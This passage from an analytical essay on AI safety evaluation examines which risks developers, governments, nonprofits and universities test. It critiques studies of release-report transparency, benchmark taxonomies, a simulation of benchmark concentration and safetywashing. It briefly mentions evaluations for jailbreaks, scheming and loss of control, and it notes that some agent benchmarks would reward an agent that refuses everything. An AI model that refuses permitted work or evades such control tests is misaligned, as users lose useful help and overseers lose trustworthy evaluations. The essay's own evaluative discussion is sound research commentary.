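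Other interviewees gave reasons less related to incentives. One found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other topics. Another thought most of the seven topics lacked meaningful tests, and someone at a nonprofit said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. Measuring emissions also requires knowing where a data center gets its power, and some computing providers won't even disclose the center's zip code.

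Environmental costs are the best case for separating these explanations. Developers used to report them more often, so they knew how, and the task had not become harder to understand when they stopped. Scores on this topic also differed by type of developer, averaging 1.50 for academic developers, 1.33 for nonprofits and 0.59 for companies. This supports the causal claim because it compares different developers on the same topic. However, the sample contains only eight academic models and 12 from nonprofits, and their developers may have had easier access to information about the computers they used.

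### How far the comparison can be trusted

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes partly from how the team collected and scored its sources. If a developer's report didn't cover privacy, the team gave it a zero for privacy. An outside paper on bias got no such zero, because the team found it by searching for bias and scored it on that subject.

Of the 1,302 scores for release reports, 873 are zeros, and the average at release is about 0.56. The published average of 0.77 seems to include fuller reports that developers issued later. Excluding the zeros raises the average at release to about 1.7 and removes roughly half of the gap with outsiders.

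Some of the remaining difference is also unsurprising, because apart from leaderboards, the team kept outsiders' work only if it was peer-reviewed, and reviewers expect a paper to explain its methods. The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test is, so a worthless test with excellent documentation could get a 3.

The search terms affected the results. For sensitive content, the team searched for words including "harm," "toxic" and "culture," which appear in many AI papers. For labor, it used only "labor" and "moderation." Better terms might still have found little, because much of the evidence about working conditions comes from journalists and unions, who don't usually publish in peer-reviewed computer science venues. The zero in the last column of the table therefore does not mean that nobody outside the companies has studied working conditions.

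Reuel and colleagues also excluded joint reports with AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these cover other risks, such as biosecurity. This exclusion makes sense in a study of social impacts, but it means the study can't show that outsiders in general care more about these impacts than companies do. METR's work on Mythos 5.1, for example, was about automated AI research. A similar study of hacking, weapons and scheming would probably find long reports from the companies and nothing from most universities.

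The figures for developers alone are more dependable. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85 percent. Most release reports clearly had little or nothing on bias, privacy or labor. The comparison with outsiders still holds for six of the seven topics after adjusting for the developer's type and country. The paper extends it to the seventh, labor, but there were no outside results on labor to compare with, so that estimate is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

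### Which risks published benchmarks specify

Many people can write safety benchmarks and still neglect a risk. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people were aware of each risk and how well they understood it.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Bias tests with fixed sentence patterns |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
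| Familiar from other research but rarely treated as a safety problem | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Groups of AI agents copying one another |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 used fixed data and 143 tested single exchanges, although many people have long conversations with chatbots. Only 72 listed the risks they did not cover. If a model passed one of the other 138, its developer might not realize that the benchmark had never tested, for instance, whether the model gives in after several requests.

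Most benchmarks also weight all failures equally. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 of them. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Under a simple failure rate, a model that tells one cruel joke in 100 answers gets the same score as a model that provides one working nerve agent recipe in 100.

Scoring mistakes can also change priorities. Yu and colleagues weighted failure rates by real use, and their published figures make unsafe answers about violence and extremism look roughly ten times as frequent as those about sexual content. But their own inputs give about 1.5 unsafe answers per thousand queries for violence and extremism, and 9 per thousand for sexual content. A team that used the published figures to decide what to fix first would choose the wrong problem.

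The count of known risks is weak evidence about testers' influence, because the review did not record where the benchmarks' authors worked. Anyone who writes a fixed set of questions has to start from a harm they can describe, so the count of 170 shows what benchmarks are suited to, whoever writes them. Red teaming is better at finding unexpected problems, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but that team needed specialists and a version of the model without biological safeguards. A graduate student with neither can still write a benchmark, so the distribution of access and money may help explain why there are so many benchmarks.

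Popular products also attract more scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, and attributed this mainly to the models' popularity. Focusing on popular models can be a sensible use of limited time. In the trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5 percent of conversations about suicide attempts. Because far more American teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, Yu and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's potential harm at about 14 times as great. However, people who rely on a less popular model, perhaps because it works in their language, may get little benefit from this testing.

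### Which testers cover which risks

The next table combines these findings with examples from company, government and independent testing. "Unknown" marks a missing count or example. It doesn't mean that nobody does the work.

| Risk | Model developers | Government institutes | Specialist nonprofits and firms | Universities and public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI | SecureBio | LAB-Bench, SALAD-Bench |
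| Hacking | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI, CAISI | Unknown | Cybench |
| Loss of control | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI | METR, Apollo Research | Six of 40 agent benchmarks |
| Manipulation | Anthropic, Google | AISI | FAR.AI | SALAD-Bench |
| Bias and stereotypes | A third of release reports | CAICT | YUX | BBQ, BharatBBQ, HESEIA |
| Harm to teenagers in distress | Meta, on rivals' chatbots | Unknown | Unknown | Trial benchmark by Yu and colleagues |
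| Privacy | A sixth of release reports | Joint test led by Singapore | Unknown | 162 outside results |
| Environmental costs | Two-fifths of release reports | Unknown | Unknown | 154 outside results |
| Labor conditions | 8% of release reports | Unknown | Unknown | No results in the peer-reviewed search |

The first four rows include most of the testers who can examine unreleased models. Outsiders can study many of the harms in the lower rows using public products, though measuring energy use or working conditions requires information that companies hold. This pattern fits the idea that testers' access affects which risks they study, but it also fits a more benign explanation, that universities see governments already testing for weapons risks and choose other topics.

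*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the large-scale risks covered by the EU AI Act. None of the questions tested the abilities most closely connected with losing control of an AI system. METR, Apollo Research and AISI do work on this, but someone who read only public benchmark results might have concluded that nobody was testing for it. Most of these benchmarks were written to measure performance on well-defined tasks, which makes the gap less surprising.

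Benchmarks for AI agents have begun to cover autonomy and control, but a risk can have several benchmarks and still be tested narrowly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists six that deal mainly with autonomy and control. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarizes a long conversation to save space. Nine others deal mainly with groups of agents, all in closed environments with limited tools. Only two of the nine measure whether the agents remain useful as well as safe, so an agent that refuses to do anything could do well on most of them.

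### A simulation of popular tests

A few tests attract most of the citations, as the authority scores showed. Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation to explore how this happens. One evaluator arrives at each step. With a small probability γ, the birth rate, she publishes a new test. Otherwise she picks an existing test i with this probability:

Pᵢ = Aᵢ^α × exp(−βOᵢ) / Σⱼ [Aⱼ^α × exp(−βOⱼ)]

A is the authority a test has built up through citations, stars and leaderboard entries. O is its "over-fit debt," the suspicion that developers have tuned their models to it. Each time an evaluator chooses a test, its A and O rise by one, and every other test's O shrinks by a small amount, δ. Setting α above 1 gives popular tests more than their proportional share of new users, and β controls how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests.

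If two tests have authority of 100 and 25, and α is 1.5, as in the simulation, their weights before any penalty are 1,000 and 125. The next evaluator then has an 89 percent chance of choosing the first test, although it holds only 80 percent of the authority. If the tests also have debts of 60 and 20, and β is 0.05, the highest value Cebrian and colleagues tried, the weights drop to about 50 and 46, and the first test's chance falls to 52 percent.

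They ran the simulation for 10,000 steps at each combination of birth rate and penalty, then measured concentration with the HHI. When almost no new tests appeared, one test came to dominate. They report that the index fell below 0.2 once the birth rate reached about 0.0001, and stayed low almost regardless of the penalty. They conclude that introducing new tests reduces concentration far more than discouraging the use of old ones.

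That threshold cannot be right as described. At a birth rate of 0.0001, a run of 10,000 steps would produce one new test on average, and about 37 percent of runs would produce none. But the HHI can't fall below 0.2 with fewer than six tests, because five equally popular tests give exactly 0.2. The paper doesn't state how many tests exist at the start. If there is one, a run needs at least five new tests to get below 0.2, which would happen about 0.4 percent of the time. If there are many and one tends to become dominant, a single new test is unlikely to prevent that. At the highest birth rate in the simulation, 0.002, about 20 new tests would appear, so a low HHI is at least possible.

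The small effect of the penalty is also odd, because the penalty nearly erased the leader's advantage in the example with two tests. Starting with only one test would explain the small effect, since nobody can abandon an overused test when there is no other. But then the finding that one test dominates when nobody writes another is true by definition.

Companies kept relying on a few old safety datasets while researchers released dozens of new ones, which suggests that new tests alone are not enough. The simulation also does not account for the tests' topics. Twenty new jailbreak benchmarks could lower the HHI without drawing any attention to privacy or labor.

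### The value and the cost of shared tests

Having many separate tests makes results hard to compare. If ten developers each report a different test of medical advice, a hospital can't tell which chatbot is safest. Solanke argues that fragmentation is a bigger problem for the field than a shortage of benchmarks. More tests would worsen the fragmentation unless test makers also agreed on what the scores mean.

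A drawback of sharing a test is that developers improve whatever it rewards. Cebrian and colleagues point out that the institution running a popular test also decides which tasks to add and what counts as failure. Even if it acts in good faith, its budget and interests influence what others work on, and problems the test doesn't cover can go unnoticed for longer.

A popular test may not measure safety well. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' scores on a dozen ability tests into the single measure that best captured the differences between models. They then compared that measure with scores on supposed safety tests. They classed MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well a model's answers satisfy people, as alignment tests. The correlation with ability was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, and the researchers counted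 anything under 40 percent as low.

A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better score and present it as progress on safety. A test whose scores rise with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. But such correlations show why the number of tests on a subject is a poor guide to how well anyone has measured it. These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and they would not apply well to weapons tests, where greater ability usually means greater danger.

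Some critics see popular benchmarks as instruments of power. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression, which describes how ordinary institutions can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. They argue that researchers have to compete on tests they did not choose, while rich companies are best placed to profit from the results. People who work on neglected languages get little recognition because the best-known tests don't reward their work. Annotators take part but have no authority, because they must follow the client's definition of a good answer.

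Although anyone may publish a benchmark, Branford and Kraft argue that few people can get one adopted, and that refusing to compete on the established tests can damage a career. Their argument is persuasive for academic research on AI abilities, where a high score brings prestige. Calling this oppression seems excessive for well-paid researchers, who can usually change subjects, but less so for annotators, who may lose their income if they object to the instructions.

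The critique fits safety testing less well, because companies often ignore public safety benchmarks. Several of its main examples, including FrontierMath and Meta's selective reporting on Llama 4, concern tests of ability rather than safety. Weakening shared tests would not necessarily spread power more widely, because when companies rely on private tests, their own staff decide what counts as safe and critics can't challenge questions they haven't seen.
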